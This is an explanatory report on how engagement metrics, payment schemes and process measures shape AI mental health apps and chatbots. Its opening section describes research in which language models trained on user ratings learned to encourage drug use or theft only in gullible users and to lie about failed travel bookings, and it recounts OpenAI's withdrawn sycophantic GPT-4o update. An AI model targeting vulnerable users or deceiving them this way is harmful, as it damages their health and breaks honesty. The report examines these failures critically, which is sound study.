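Williams, Carroll and colleagues (2024), in *On Targeted Manipulation and Deception when Optimizing LLMs for User Feedback*, trained small language models on thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings from users played by other language models. In a therapy-style setting, these users described a temptation, such as taking drugs or stealing, and gave a thumbs-up to replies that encouraged it. The main model, Llama-3-8B-Instruct, already had safety training and at first gave almost no such replies. Within a few rounds it encouraged users to give in, sometimes with advice on how to do it.

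The researchers acknowledged that many people in therapy would prefer a hard truth to encouragement they know is bad for them, so they ran a version in which only 2% of users rewarded harmful replies. Background notes implied that these users were gullible or too dependent on the chatbot, and that the others were independent. The trained model encouraged harmful behaviour in the 2% and behaved appropriately with everyone else. The result also held when the notes did not reveal who was gullible.

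Harm to so few users would barely change average outcomes. If 2% of an app's users got worse by five points on the PHQ-9 and nobody else changed, the average would worsen by 0.1 points.

Williams and colleagues tried two remedies. Mixing in ordinary safety training did little, even when it made up three-quarters of the data. Having another model remove harmful conversations from the training data worked better, but no version of the filter worked well in every setting. In a separate setting, where the chatbot booked travel and the booking tool failed, filtering stopped the chatbot from lying about the booking, but it learned to talk users out of the trip instead.

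Standard tests for flattery and toxic language mostly failed to detect the harmful replies. When 2% of users rewarded such replies, the trained model scored about the same as the original on these tests. Safety training improved some scores without making the therapy replies less harmful.

These experiments show that training on ratings can produce such behaviour, but not how often it happens in practice. The researchers designed the simulated users to reward harm, and each therapy conversation contained only one reply from the model. The models were also far weaker than those of 2026. Training over conversations of up to ten steps was too unstable to show a further increase in harm, so the study provides little evidence about the effects of training on user retention over weeks.

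### The withdrawn GPT-4o update

OpenAI had a related problem with real users. On 25 April 2025, it finished releasing an update to GPT-4o, then a main model in ChatGPT, and began withdrawing the update three days later. OpenAI said the update made the model validate users' doubts, fuel their anger, urge impulsive actions and reinforce negative emotions. AI researchers call such excessive agreeableness sycophancy.

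The update had added a reward signal based on thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings, changed the model's memory, and used fresher data. Each change had looked beneficial alone. OpenAI believes that together they weakened the main reward signal, which had limited sycophancy. It also believes that user ratings probably made the shift larger, since users sometimes prefer agreeable replies. In its first statement, quoted by the programmer Simon Willison (2025), the company admitted that it had "focused too much on short-term feedback".

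OpenAI's account fits the mechanism in Lena's example, but it is weaker evidence than an experiment. OpenAI called its explanation an early assessment and published no figures that separate the effect of ratings from the effects of the other changes. ChatGPT is also a general chatbot, not an AI care system, and OpenAI reported no data on users' symptoms. Newer models generally did better in the audit described earlier, so developers can reduce the problem.

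OpenAI's decision to launch the update was a separate mistake from those made in training. The company had tested the update on a small number of users, who seemed to like it. Some expert testers felt the model's behaviour was slightly off, but OpenAI had no launch test for sycophancy and went with the users' response. It has since promised to block launches over problems with a model's behaviour, even when user tests look good.

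### How A/B tests select features

In an A/B test, a company randomly shows some users one version of a product and the rest another, then keeps the version that scores better. This is a randomised trial, so it can reliably show whether a new feature brings more people back. With enough users, it can detect a difference too small for anyone to notice. But if the company measures only retention, it learns nothing about the feature's effect on symptoms.

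When the test is repeated, this gap shapes how the app develops. A team that tries a new feature every fortnight and keeps whatever raises retention will, after two years, have an app shaped by about 50 such decisions. The app may become hard to leave even if no one intended that. Small effects on symptoms could also accumulate unnoticed, because each test compares the new version only with the previous one.

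A team that judges changes by retention can even reject an improvement. Suppose 60 of every 100 users are normally still active in week eight. A better exercise helps 20 of the 60 who would have stayed to recover by week four, and they leave because they no longer need the app. Retention falls from 60% to 40%, and the team drops the exercise.

Research prototypes can also be designed to maximise engagement. In *Talking to an AI Mirror*, Shirvani, Liu and colleagues (2025) set out to do this with a mental health chatbot. They built chatbots that imitate the user, speaking as the user's future self, and compared them with a generic counsellor chatbot in a study of 180 people. The imitations produced higher emotional and cognitive engagement, meaning roughly that people felt more involved and found the approach more suitable. Shirvani and colleagues note that greater engagement does not guarantee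 better mental health. Their result is a reason to test such a chatbot's effect on symptoms before preferring it in treatment.

The trials of persuasive design showed that techniques for raising engagement do not reliably raise it. A company that runs A/B tests can discard the techniques that fail, so its app may hold people's attention much better than the average app in those trials, without a corresponding gain in how well it treats them.

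### Payment in Germany

Germany's statutory health insurers have paid for approved health apps, known as DiGA, since 2020. A doctor or psychotherapist prescribes the app, or the insurer approves it directly. Patients had activated these apps about 1.6 million times by the end of 2025, at a cost of roughly €400 million, according to the insurers' national association (GKV-Spitzenverband, 2026). Mental health was the largest category, with 35 apps.

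App makers set their own price for the first year, after which a negotiated price applies, averaging €227 per quarter. Payers became interested in use because a patient who opens the app once costs as much as one who finishes every exercise. In response, the law requires at least 20% of the price to depend on success from 2026, according to an industry entry in the German parliament's lobby register, *Ausgestaltung der DiGA-Verordnung* (Lobbyregister, 2026). That is about €45 of the average negotiated price.

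A German ordinance in force since 1 February 2026 sets out how makers of digital health applications must measure success. The law firm Covington's summary, *Germany changes rules for digital health applications* (2026), describes the purpose as showing measurable patient benefits in real-world use. The ordinance, *Zweite Verordnung zur Änderung der Digitale Gesundheitsanwendungen-Verordnung* (Bundesgesetzblatt, 2026), introduces the measures in stages, with those closest to patient benefit last.

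| What makers report | How they collect it | First report due |
|---|---|---|
| Minutes and sessions per week, and drop-outs | Usage data | April 2027 |
| Satisfaction | Five ratings from 0 to 10, halfway through | April 2028 |
| Change in health | One question at the end, with seven answers from "very much worse" to "very much better" | April 2028 |
| Symptoms or other condition-specific measures | Validated questionnaires at the start and end, from January 2028 | April 2029 |

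Makers must also state how many minutes and sessions a week they recommend, and justify the figures. Most of the adherence studies that Sieverink and colleagues reviewed neither stated nor justified a recommended amount of use.

The definition of dropping out is easier to exploit. A user of an app with a 90-day course counts as a dropout after not opening it for three weeks. Someone who opens it for a few seconds every 20 days never counts as one, so a well-timed notification could improve the dropout figures without treating anyone. The reporting form lists people who use the app for the whole period under the heading "Erfolg der Nutzung", or success of use. Average minutes of use would reveal some of this empty use, but not whether longer sessions helped.

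The health data have different weaknesses. Users can choose whether to answer, makers are allowed to remind each user only once, and the first health question appears inside the app, where drop-outs are unlikely to see it. Makers must report the response rate and give results with and without drop-outs, which will help readers judge how far to trust the averages. But the scheme has no comparison group. Apps admitted only because they improve how care works, for instance by making it easier to coordinate, do not have to report on patients' health.

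Whether this rewards engagement or recovery depends on how the results affect the price. The health ministry's draft, Bundesgesundheitsministerium (2025), lets insurers and makers negotiate that. If they tie the 20% to retention, makers will earn it by keeping people in the app. Makers will have reason to improve symptom scores if the 20% depends on those instead, but they could also do so by recruiting patients who were likely to recover anyway.

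GKV-Spitzenverband reports that both insurers and makers expect the scheme to add bureaucracy and produce no useful knowledge. It adds that the law provides for success-based prices from January 2026, more than a year before the first usage data are due. GAIA, a developer of health apps, rejects the planned measurement in its register entry, *Änderung der Anwendungsbegleitenden Erfolgsmessung für DiGA* (Lobbyregister, 2025), and asks for one based on outcomes.

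A later proposal would tie payment to retention much more directly. According to Deutsches Ärzteblatt's *Digitalverband warnt vor neuen DiGA-Abschlägen* (2026), an amendment to an emergency care bill would cut an app's price from 1 January 2027 by the share of users who stop within the first 28 days. If 30% stopped, a price of €227 would fall to about €159. Reducing that share to 20% would earn the maker almost €23 more per user, whether or not anyone's symptoms improved. The makers' association objects that some patients stop because they reach their goal early or go into hospital. It also says that success-based pay takes effect in 2027, not 2026.

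The Bundestag passed the emergency care reform on 15 October (Deutsches Ärzteblatt, *Bundestag beschließt Notfallreform im dritten Anlauf*, 2026). If the final law includes the cut, makers will have a strong financial reason to keep patients from leaving early, more than a year before they must first report any change in patients' health.

### Medicare's billing codes

Medicare, the American public insurance program for people over 65 and some younger disabled people, mainly pays for clinicians' work. Since January 2025 it has had three billing codes for digital mental health treatment. G0552 covers supplying a program and teaching the patient to use it, once per course of treatment. G0553 covers the first 20 minutes a month that a clinician spends reviewing the patient's data and managing the treatment, with at least one live contact. G0554 covers each further 20 minutes. The program must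 be authorised as a medical device and support a clinician's treatment plan, so an ordinary consumer chatbot doesn't qualify.

None of these payments rises with the patient's minutes or falls if symptoms persist. The first code pays for starting treatment, and the other two pay for supervising it. Continued use still matters indirectly, since a clinician has little to review once a patient abandons the program. These codes give a developer less reason to lengthen sessions than a price cut for drop-outs does, but they don't directly reward recovery either.

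### When it makes sense to reward use

The simplest argument for rewarding use is that a program cannot treat someone who never opens it. In Germany, about 18% of the apps that doctors prescribed or insurers approved had not been activated by the end of 2025. The argument is strong for people who leave before reaching the active part of a treatment, but much weaker for those who have already learned the skill it teaches. The Limbic Care trial does not support paying for every extra minute of use.

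Developers can also argue that people return to what helps them. This argument is reasonable when users feel the benefit quickly and can easily leave, as with a breathing exercise that helps someone fall asleep. It is weak for treatments like Lena's, where the useful step is unpleasant and the benefit comes later.

Payers also have a practical reason to tie payment to use, because usage data arrive quickly and cover everyone who starts. Germany's first symptom data are due two years after its first usage data and will come only from volunteers. The industry association behind the lobby register entry on success-based prices warns that voluntary answers will distort the results. Use is therefore a sensible minimum condition for payment. A payer could refuse to pay for an app that a patient never really tries, and AOK, a large group of German insurers, wants a compulsory trial period, according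 to APOTHEKE ADHOC's *AOK fordert Verbot von Rezeptservices*. Beyond that minimum, payers who want patients to recover have to tie payment to recovery. The PHQ-9 takes only a few minutes to complete, but patients who have stopped using the app are hard to reach.

A developer that claims to optimise for outcomes should be able to show which measure it used to decide whether to keep a feature. The most convincing record would include a feature the developer removed because patients did no better with it, even though they returned more often. It would also include symptom scores from people who had stopped using the app. For a chatbot, the developer should be able to say how much user ratings count in training and what the model does when a user asks to skip a difficult exercise.

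Payment can push developers to produce evidence of benefit, as Germany's admission rules show. An app can stay on the list of admitted apps only if its maker demonstrates a benefit to patients or an improvement in their care. Of the 74 apps admitted by the end of 2025, 14 had such evidence from the start and 34 more produced it later, though a fifth of those 34 then had to accept a narrower range of use. Another 16 lost their place because they could not show a benefit, and 10 were still on trial.

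## Which process measures predict improvement

Developers and payers rely on usage data partly because symptom scores arrive late and many patients never supply them. Another process measure might help if it showed within a few weeks whether a program is working. Candidates include early changes in symptoms, homework quality, use of skills in daily life, the patient's bond with a therapist or program, and ratings of the therapy.

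### How to validate a process measure

A process measure should predict how much more a patient will improve, after allowing for how ill they were at the start and how much they have already improved. Otherwise it may add no information beyond the symptom questionnaire.

A clinician who wants to spot patients likely to do badly only needs a measure that predicts outcomes. For a developer choosing between two versions of an app, the measure must also change when the treatment changes, and across many trials, treatments that improve the measure more should also improve outcomes more.

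The statistician Ross Prentice proposed a strict test for surrogates in 1989. Athey, Chetty and colleagues (2019), in *The Surrogate Index*, state it as an independence condition. Once we know someone's score on the surrogate, learning which treatment they received should not improve our prediction of their outcome. In other words, the treatment's whole effect must pass through the surrogate.

In the Limbic Care trial, minutes of use alone were not enough to predict improvement. Within both the app group and the workbook group, people who spent more time with the material improved more. But the app group spent almost four times as long as the workbook group and improved no more. An app user and a workbook user who had each spent half an hour would therefore have different expected outcomes.

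Researchers can also validate a surrogate by comparing trials. They plot each treatment's effect on the process measure against its effect on symptoms, with one dot per trial. If the dots lie close to a rising line, a new treatment's effect on the measure predicts its effect on symptoms well. This trial-level analysis largely avoids the problem of motivation because it compares randomised groups, but it needs many trials that recorded the same measure in both groups. The meta-analysis of persuasive design came fairly close to this kind of analysis, with 17 trials, and found no significant relationship between completion and how well an app worked.

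Athey and colleagues combine several short-term measures into a surrogate index. They use existing records to estimate how strongly each measure predicts the long-term outcome, then multiply each of these weights by the new treatment's effect on that measure. With two measures, the formula is:

*predicted effect on outcome = (weight 1 × effect on measure 1) + (weight 2 × effect on measure 2)*

Suppose that among past patients, each extra point of PHQ-9 improvement by week three was associated with 0.6 points more improvement by week 26, and each extra finished lesson with 0.2 points more. A new version of the app improves week-three scores by an extra 0.5 points and leads patients to finish two more lessons. Its predicted benefit at week 26 is (0.6 × 0.5) + (0.2 × 2), or 0.7 points. But if past patients who finished more lessons did better only because they were more motivated, the two extra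 lessons add nothing and the real benefit is 0.3 points, an error that can't be detected from the formula alone.

Athey and colleagues tested their method on a job training program in California. They treated one site as a new experiment and built the index from three others. Employment in the first six quarters was enough to estimate the program's effect on employment over nine years. They acknowledge that the assumptions may fail in any single case, so they recommend building a library of indices that have matched long-term results in several studies. A library for therapy would need many trials with the same process measures and long follow-up. Those trials will be hard to assemble while app researchers measure engagement in so many ways.

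### Early symptom change

Patients whose symptom scores fall in the first few weeks usually finish treatment with lower scores than those who improve slowly at first. Early change is one of the more dependable predictors of outcome in psychotherapy research, but this is partly because the early drop is included in the total improvement.

Suppose a treatment lasts eight weeks, and each week's change in symptoms is random and unrelated to any other week's. The change over the first two weeks will still have a correlation of 0.5 with the total change, because two weeks are a quarter of the treatment and the square root of a quarter is a half. But a clinician could not use it to predict change over the remaining six weeks. A fair test therefore has to compare early change with later change.

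Early change is part of the outcome being measured, so it can predict the final result well without showing why a patient is improving. *The association between patient engagement and treatment outcome in guided internet-delivered CBT* gives an example. Hammerfald, Jahren and Solbakken (2025) analysed the records of 514 patients who took guided courses for anxiety or depression from Braive, a company that employs one of the researchers. Patients filled in questionnaires at intake, had a half-hour video call with a clinician, and started the course an average of about nine days after the questionnaires.

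Anxiety had already dropped sharply by the second module, when patients first answered the GAD-7 within the course. Among the 258 people with both scores, the average fall was as large as the standard deviation of the individual changes. Depression fell by about a third of a standard deviation between intake and the first module. The later modules can't have caused these falls, because patients hadn't reached them yet.

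Hammerfald and colleagues suggest that deciding to start treatment, being assessed or receiving a personal recommendation may have helped. The intake procedure probably also exaggerated the drop in anxiety scores. Only people who scored high on two screening questions received the GAD-7, which tends to select people having a bad week, whose scores would tend to fall anyway. An AI care system would be wrong to take the drop as proof that its lessons suited the patient.

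In a randomised trial these influences affect both groups equally, so a difference in early change is better evidence that one treatment works faster. But the difference may not last. In the Australian trial of reminder emails, among people with both anxiety and depression, those who received emails were doing better than those who did not at the end of the course, but not after a year. A developer could also produce quick gains by starting with soothing content and delaying exposure, which might leave patients worse off later.

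### Modules, minutes and messages

The Braive courses had 10 to 12 weekly modules, and 42 psychologists gave patients feedback by message or video call. On average, patients started about seven modules and completed 63% of the assigned activities. They logged in 34 times and spent almost 11 hours on the platform, including calls.

Many of these indicators rose and fell together, so Hammerfald and colleagues combined them into four scores:

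- modules started and activities completed
- logins and minutes
- messages and words the patient wrote
- messages and words the clinician wrote

Patients who worked through more modules and activities improved faster in both anxiety and depression. Patients with more logins and minutes improved slightly more slowly in anxiety, and neither measure predicted improvement in depression. The amount that patients and clinicians wrote to each other did not predict improvement in either condition.

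Minutes of use may be a poor indicator of improvement because exposure mostly happens away from the screen. Minutes also partly reflect age, which had no clear effect on outcomes. Patients aged 45 to 65 averaged 807 minutes, compared with 502 for those aged 20 to 25, perhaps because older patients read more slowly or have longer calls.

Adding the engagement scores to the statistical model explained a further 44% of the variation in how fast depression improved. The 44% refers to differences between trend lines that the model estimated after removing much of the random movement in people's scores, so it is not directly comparable with the 2.6% implied by the pooled app trials.

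The way the study measured improvement also favours modules as a predictor. Patients answered questionnaires only while they were active in the course, and the analysis used each person's last score as their final score. Someone who left after three modules and then recovered would count as having barely improved. The results were almost the same without carrying scores forward, but that analysis also lacked scores from after patients left. The study also excluded anyone who completed fewer than two modules. It supports counting modules instead of minutes, but it doesn't show that pushing people through modules would help them.

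### Homework quantity and quality

Homework quantity is how much of the assigned work a patient does, and quality is how well they do it. Therapists rated both in *Does remote match reality?*, a comparison of an app with face-to-face CBT for panic disorder. They scored quantity from 0 (nothing) to 3 (more than assigned) and quality from 0 (unsatisfactory) to 3 (excellent). They judged quality by whether the patient had applied the reasoning behind the treatment.

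In meta-analyses, patients who do more homework consistently improve more. *Homework assignments in cognitive and behavioral therapy* (Deane, Kazantzis and Ronan, 2000) found a correlation of 0.22. *The Relationship Between Homework Compliance and Therapy Outcomes* (Mausbach, Moore and colleagues, 2010) pooled 23 newer studies with 2,183 people and found a correlation of 0.26 (confidence interval 0.19 to 0.33), which would account for about 7% of the variation in outcomes.

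*Quantity and Quality of Homework Compliance* (Kazantzis, Whittington and colleagues, 2016) found that, across 17 studies, the quantity and quality of patients' homework were almost equally related to improvement at the end of treatment. At follow-up, quality appeared to be about twice as strongly related to improvement as quantity.

| | Quantity: effect size (95% interval) | Quality: effect size (95% interval) |
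|---|---|---|
| End of treatment | 0.79 (0.57 to 1.02), 15 studies | 0.78 (0.03 to 1.53), 3 studies |
| Follow-up | 0.51 (0.28 to 0.74), 7 studies | 1.07 (0.06 to 2.08), 3 studies |

The figures for quality come from only three studies with 417 patients, and their intervals run from almost no effect to a very large one. These data are too thin to settle whether quality matters more than quantity, and people have drawn opposite conclusions from them. Freeman (2026), in *Where Does Change Actually Happen in CBT?*, writes that quality appears particularly relevant to lasting gains, while the Beck Institute's *What is the status of homework in cognitive behavior therapy* concludes that quantity and quality differ little.

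Unlike most process measures, homework has some experimental support, from studies comparing CBT with and without it. Deane and colleagues found that including homework had an effect equivalent to a correlation of 0.36. Freeman reports that in the most careful comparisons from a 2010 meta-analysis, which varied only the homework, about 62% of patients improved with homework and 38% without. These percentages add up to 100, which suggests that they are a conventional way of displaying a correlation of about 0.24, not a count of actual patients.

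These experiments support assigning homework, but they don't show that raising completion from 60% to 80% would help, and a recent trial gives some reason to doubt it. Hovmand, Falkenström and colleagues (2025), in *What is the effect of homework engagement in group cognitive behavioral therapy*, studied 164 patients who had been randomly assigned to group CBT for their own diagnosis or to a version designed for several diagnoses. Patients who did homework more frequently had slightly fewer symptoms the following week, though the interval for this effect nearly included zero. Initial analysis suggested that patients in the diagnosis-specific groups did more homework, but their overall outcomes were no better.

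So homework predicted differences in improvement between patients but not between treatments. One trial of this size can't settle whether homework is a valid surrogate, especially as the two therapies also differed in content. Still, a trial-level analysis would consist of many such comparisons, and this one doesn't support using homework as a surrogate.

### Skill use and skill competence

A patient can complete a worksheet without using the skill it teaches. Skill use means applying a technique in daily life, and skill competence means applying it well. For example, a patient who fears buses might stay on one until the fear eases. Both reflect how CBT is supposed to work more closely than homework counts do.

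The content of practice may matter more than the amount. *Homework adherence in exposure-based CBT for youth with obsessive-compulsive disorder* (Pine, Liu and colleagues, 2026) followed 137 patients aged 7 to 17 through ten sessions. Clinicians rated homework from 0 (none) to 6 (effort beyond what they had assigned). Each extra point on a patient's average rating was associated with 2.4 times the odds of responding to treatment.

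Homework from the later sessions, which was mostly exposure, predicted how fast symptoms fell, but early homework, which mostly involved learning about OCD and planning, did not. Exposure may be the part of treatment that works. But some patients were already improving by the later sessions, which may have made it easier for them to face what they feared. Clinicians may also have rated homework more generously when they could see a patient getting better.

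*Grant Report on Anxiety-CBT* describes a similar contrast among anxious young people. Those who did more CBT homework improved more in daily functioning, while those who did more relaxation homework improved less. The relaxation group had only 17 people, so this is weak evidence at most. If the finding holds up, a score that counts relaxation and exposure equally could reward the wrong activity.

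Mediation studies test whether skills explain a treatment's effect. Researchers first check whether people assigned to a course use the skills more than a control group, then whether those who use them more also improve more. Studies of internet CBT have found this pattern. But random assignment can only establish that the course increases skill use, not that skill use reduces symptoms. Motivation or early improvement could still explain why people who use the skills more improve more. Either could also explain why people in the RESiLIENT trial who filled in more worksheets were less depressed.

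Studies that link skill use to improvement can be more convincing if they track when each change happens. If skill use rises in week three and symptoms fall in week five, the fall can't have caused the earlier rise, but a third factor could still have caused both. To rule that out, researchers would have to randomly assign something that changes skill use and little else, such as extra coaching on exposure within the same course.

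Measuring skills and habits of thought is also difficult. *Ecological momentary assessment as a measure of intervention change* compares a conventional questionnaire on rumination, or dwelling on distress, with brief questions that participants answered on several occasions in daily life. At any one time, the two measures agreed moderately, with correlations of 0.28 to 0.47. But the changes they recorded were almost unrelated, with correlations of 0.03 in one dataset and 0.20 in another, neither significant.

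Yet both measures of rumination helped to predict improvement in depression. They seem to capture different things, and the effect of treatment was larger on the questionnaire (0.37 standard deviations) than on the other measure (0.14). A developer could make the same program look better or worse at reducing rumination by choosing one measure over the other.

### Therapeutic alliance

Therapeutic alliance is a patient's bond with a therapist or program and their agreement on goals and tasks. Patients usually rate it on a questionnaire. Meta-analyses of face-to-face therapy have found a correlation of a little under 0.3 between alliance and outcome, and results for guided internet programs are similar.

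Part of this link may come from improvement strengthening the alliance, since people tend to think well of a therapist who is helping them. Freeman also describes research by Robert DeRubeis and colleagues in which a modest alliance was enough to get patients started on homework, and completing the homework then strengthened the alliance.

Dartmouth's *First Therapy Chatbot Trial Yields Mental Health Benefits* (2025) reports that Therabot users rated their therapeutic alliance with the chatbot about as highly as patients rate theirs with human providers. *Engagement, Satisfaction, and Therapeutic Alliance With an AI Conversational Agent for Parents* reports average alliance scores of 4.1 for the chatbot it studied, 3.75 for Wysa and 3.36 for Woebot, compared with about 3.8 in one study of human therapy. These averages come from different people with different problems, so they don't show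 that users bond better with a chatbot than with a therapist.

Alliance scores also rise very early. In *Evaluating the Therapeutic Alliance With a Free-Text CBT Conversational Agent (Wysa)*, Beatty, Malik and colleagues (2022) found an average of 3.64 out of 5 within five days of installation. The average was higher three days later, but only 226 of the 1,205 users answered again, so the increase may partly reflect who stayed. In *Anna vs. Judith*, a randomised comparison of two AI-delivered therapies for social anxiety, alliance was already high in the first week and followed a similar course in both groups. A high early score may mean that the chatbot is pleasant to talk to, since it is too soon to know whether it works.

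### The Kai trial

A trial published in *JAMA Network Open* in April 2026 links alliance with a chatbot to engagement and symptoms. In *Efficacy of a Conversational AI Agent for Psychiatric Symptoms*, Shoshani, Gurfinkel and colleagues (2026) randomly assigned 995 distressed university students in Israel to 12 weeks of an AI program called Kai, face-to-face group therapy or a waiting list. Shoshani is also chief psychologist at Kai.ai, which makes the program, according to *Conversational AI shows promise in easing symptoms of anxiety and depression* (Dolan, 2026).

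Students with Kai ended up about 2.2 points better off on the GAD-7 than either comparison group, and 2.0 points better off on the PHQ-9 than the waiting list. *Attachment, loneliness, and social support as moderators*, a paper by the same team on what appears to be the same trial, reports that average GAD-7 scores fell from 7.2 to 6.3 with Kai but rose from about 7.5 to 8.7 in both other groups. More than half of Kai's advantage on anxiety therefore came from the other students getting worse, during what Shoshani described to Dolan as a prolonged period of national stress. Preventing that rise in anxiety would still be a real benefit. But group therapy did no better than the waiting list on anxiety, so it was a weak comparison.

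Students using Kai rated its warmth, empathy and professionalism on 15 items adapted from a scale for counsellors. ReachMD's *Conversational AI Agent Eases Psychiatric Symptoms In Randomized Trial* (2026) describes a statistical model in which a rating one standard deviation higher was associated with 0.31 standard deviations more engagement, and one standard deviation more engagement was associated with symptoms 0.58 standard deviations lower. Multiplying the two gives an indirect link of −0.18 between alliance, as measured by the ratings, and symptoms. The trial's abstract gives 0.58 as the link between alliance and symptoms, but ReachMD's version is consistent with this calculation.

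The trial randomised who received Kai, but not whether they liked it or how much they used it, and people on the waiting list had no bond with Kai to rate. The links between alliance, engagement and symptoms are therefore correlations within the group that received Kai.

Students who felt better may instead have rated Kai more warmly and kept using it. Loneliness could also explain the results, because very lonely students used Kai about twice as much as the least lonely, their anxiety improved more, and they may have valued its company more. The engagement link of 0.58 is far above the correlation of 0.16 in pooled app trials, so researchers with no stake in the product need to replicate it.

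Even if the model's causal assumptions were correct, alliance would help mainly by increasing use. Trials that raised use have mostly found little extra benefit, so people might use a warmer chatbot more without improving more. Researchers could test this by randomly assigning people to a warmer or plainer version with the same exercises and comparing both symptoms and alliance.

### Fidelity and competence of the therapy

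Fidelity ratings measure whether a therapist delivers the parts of a treatment and how skilfully the therapist adapts them to the patient. On the Cognitive Therapy Scale, trained raters score general skills such as warmth and specific skills such as helping patients examine their beliefs. The maximum score is 66, and 40 is the usual threshold for competence.

Herbener, Zachariae and colleagues (2026), in *Exploring the therapeutic competencies of large language models*, used this scale to rate a chatbot that held one CBT session with each of 65 young adults with mild to moderate distress. Dolan (2026), in *Study finds AI chatbots can conduct basic therapy sessions*, reports that the sessions lasted 30 minutes and that a second model tracked the time and prompted the chatbot when to move to the next phase.

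The chatbot reached the threshold in 30 of the 65 sessions. Its adjusted average was 38.1, compared with 40.3 for human therapists in earlier studies. The difference was not significant when the chatbot was compared with only the six most rigorous of those studies. The chatbot did better than therapists at empathy and collaboration, but was less reliable at identifying key beliefs, guiding people towards their own discoveries and adapting techniques to the individual.

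The comparison is indirect because the therapists and the chatbot had different clients and raters. The graduate students who scored the chatbot knew it was an AI and worked from text, although the scale was designed for recordings. The study also didn't test whether sessions with higher scores helped people more. Herbener told Dolan that observable skill is "not the same as clinical effectiveness".

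Overall ratings of human therapists' fidelity and competence have usually had a weak relationship with outcomes. This may be partly because therapists in trials are all well trained, so their scores vary little, and partly because the most skilled therapists sometimes treat the most difficult patients. Narrower skills may matter more. Freeman cites studies of adults and young people with depression in which therapists who were better at building homework into treatment had better results.

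Developers can raise these scores. Intelligibberish's *AI Outscores Human Therapists on CBT in Randomized Trial* (2026), a blog post, describes a Limbic study in which the same language model scored 43% higher on a version of the scale when it ran with Limbic's added software. The raters did not know which system had produced each transcript. But each participant had only one session, and the study does not show that higher-rated sessions lead to better outcomes.

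A fidelity score is most useful for checking whether a chatbot meets a minimum standard for CBT. A chatbot that never assigns practice or explores a patient's beliefs isn't delivering CBT, even if its users like it. Among chatbots that meet the minimum, nobody has shown that slightly higher scores predict faster recovery.

### The language of sessions

Therapy by text leaves a complete record, so software can look for phrases or techniques associated with improvement. Ieso, a British company whose therapists deliver CBT through typed messages, has analyzed tens of thousands of session transcripts this way. Its researchers trained a model to label what therapists were doing in each passage. Patients tended to improve more when sessions contained more CBT techniques, and less when sessions contained more talk unrelated to therapy.

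Content seems more promising than volume as a predictor of outcome. Neither the number of words in the Norwegian study nor the number of open-chat messages in the Limbic Care trial predicted improvement. But links between content and outcome can be hard to interpret, because therapists adapt to their patients. If someone arrives in crisis, a good therapist may drop the planned exercise. The transcript will then contain less CBT, and the patient may do badly for reasons unrelated to that choice.

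Researchers could test the effect of a chatbot's language directly by randomly assigning users to a version that reviews homework at the start of every session or to one that doesn't, then comparing symptoms. Until someone runs such a test, training a chatbot to produce the phrases found in successful sessions would risk copying signs of recovery instead of its causes.

### How the measures compare

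None of these studies attempted trial-level validation of a process measure, so none of the measures can yet replace symptom and functioning scores. The table ranks the measures mainly by how well they predict improvement, and secondarily by the evidence that they cause it. The order of the middle entries is a matter of judgement.

| Measure | Evidence that it predicts improvement | Evidence that it causes improvement | Ease of gaming | Availability in an automated system |
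|---|---|---|---|---|
| Early symptom change | Strong, partly because it is part of the outcome | Not applicable: it reflects change but doesn't explain it | Moderate: soothing content may bring brief relief | Good, if users answer questionnaires |
| Homework quantity | Moderate and consistent | Moderate for assigning homework, weak for raising completion | Easy | Good |
| Skill use and competence | Promising, especially for exposure | Weak to moderate, mostly from mediation studies | Moderate: users may overstate practice | Partial: most practice happens off screen |
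| Homework quality | Similar to quantity, but from three studies | Weak | Moderate: software may reward long or polished answers | Partial: someone has to validate the grading |
| Modules finished | Small to moderate | Weak | Easy | Good |
| Alliance | Moderate with therapists, uncertain with chatbots | Weak | Easy: flattery may raise it | Good, by questionnaire |
| Session language | Modest, mainly from human therapists | Weak | Easy for a chatbot trained on it | Good |
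| Fidelity ratings | Weak | Weak | Moderate: developers can train for the scale | Partial: automated ratings need expert checks |
| Minutes, logins and messages | Very weak or none | Weak: trials that raised use found little extra benefit | Very easy | Good |

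## How to test and monitor an AI care system

Until researchers validate a process measure, a test of an AI care system has to measure symptoms and functioning directly. Many published evaluations measure something else. *AI Safety Training Can be Clinically Harmful* (Suhas, Sherrill and colleagues, 2026) cites a review by Gaus and colleagues that included 114 studies of language-model systems for clients. The main outcomes in these studies were mostly measures of user experience. On average, the studies met 1.3 of 12 criteria for responsible evaluation, and a third met none.

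*Mapping Technologies, Support Functions, Evaluation Outcomes, and Safety Governance* found that studies of chatbots for cancer patients reported acceptability, user experience and engagement more often than clinical or safety outcomes. It defends this choice for pilot studies, which have to establish that people can use a system before anyone pays for a large trial. However, a pilot's satisfaction scores do not justify a developer's claim that the system treats depression.

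Ratings of conversation quality can mislead too. Suhas and colleagues gave four language models 250 scenarios from prolonged exposure, a therapy in which people with post-traumatic stress repeatedly recount the trauma. All four scored between about 0.91 and 1.00 out of 1 for acknowledging what the patient had said. But in the most severe scenarios, three of the four scored 0.22 to 0.33 for therapeutic appropriateness, often because they calmed the patient when the therapy required keeping the patient focused on the memory. Other language models did the scoring, so these figures are rough, but the gap is large.

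### What the 16% figure counts

Suhas and colleagues open their paper by saying that only 16% of chatbot interventions built on language models have undergone rigorous efficacy testing. Later they describe the 16% figure more accurately, as a share of studies, down from 50% for rule-based chatbots.

*Charting the evolution of artificial intelligence mental health chatbots* (Hua and colleagues, 2025) reviewed 160 studies published between 2020 and 2024 and sorted them by stage, from laboratory tests of the software through pilots to tests of clinical efficacy. Of the studies of language-model chatbots, 16% tested efficacy and 77% were still at early validation.

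A chatbot with five papers therefore counts five times, and a popular product that nobody has studied doesn't count at all. The 16% also includes efficacy tests whatever they found, so it isn't the share of chatbots that work. And the review ended before the trials of Therabot, Limbic Care and Kai, so the current share could be higher. (Gaus and colleagues report a different 16%, the share of studies that screened the model's output for harmful content.)

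### Tests with simulated patients

Developers can test how a chatbot handles dangerous situations without involving patients. The best-documented test of this kind is VERA-MH, from the American mental health company Spring Health. It uses one language model to simulate a user talking with the chatbot and another to evaluate the conversation.

The current version of VERA-MH, described by Belli, Bentley and colleagues (2026), tests chatbots only on suicide risk. It has 100 invented users, 30 each at high, medium and low risk and 10 at no risk. Each holds two conversations of up to 30 turns with the chatbot. The judge then answers up to 35 questions, most of them yes or no, about whether the chatbot noticed signs of risk, asked about them, directed the user to human help, was supportive, and kept within the limits of an AI. In May 2026, testing one company's model cost about $220.

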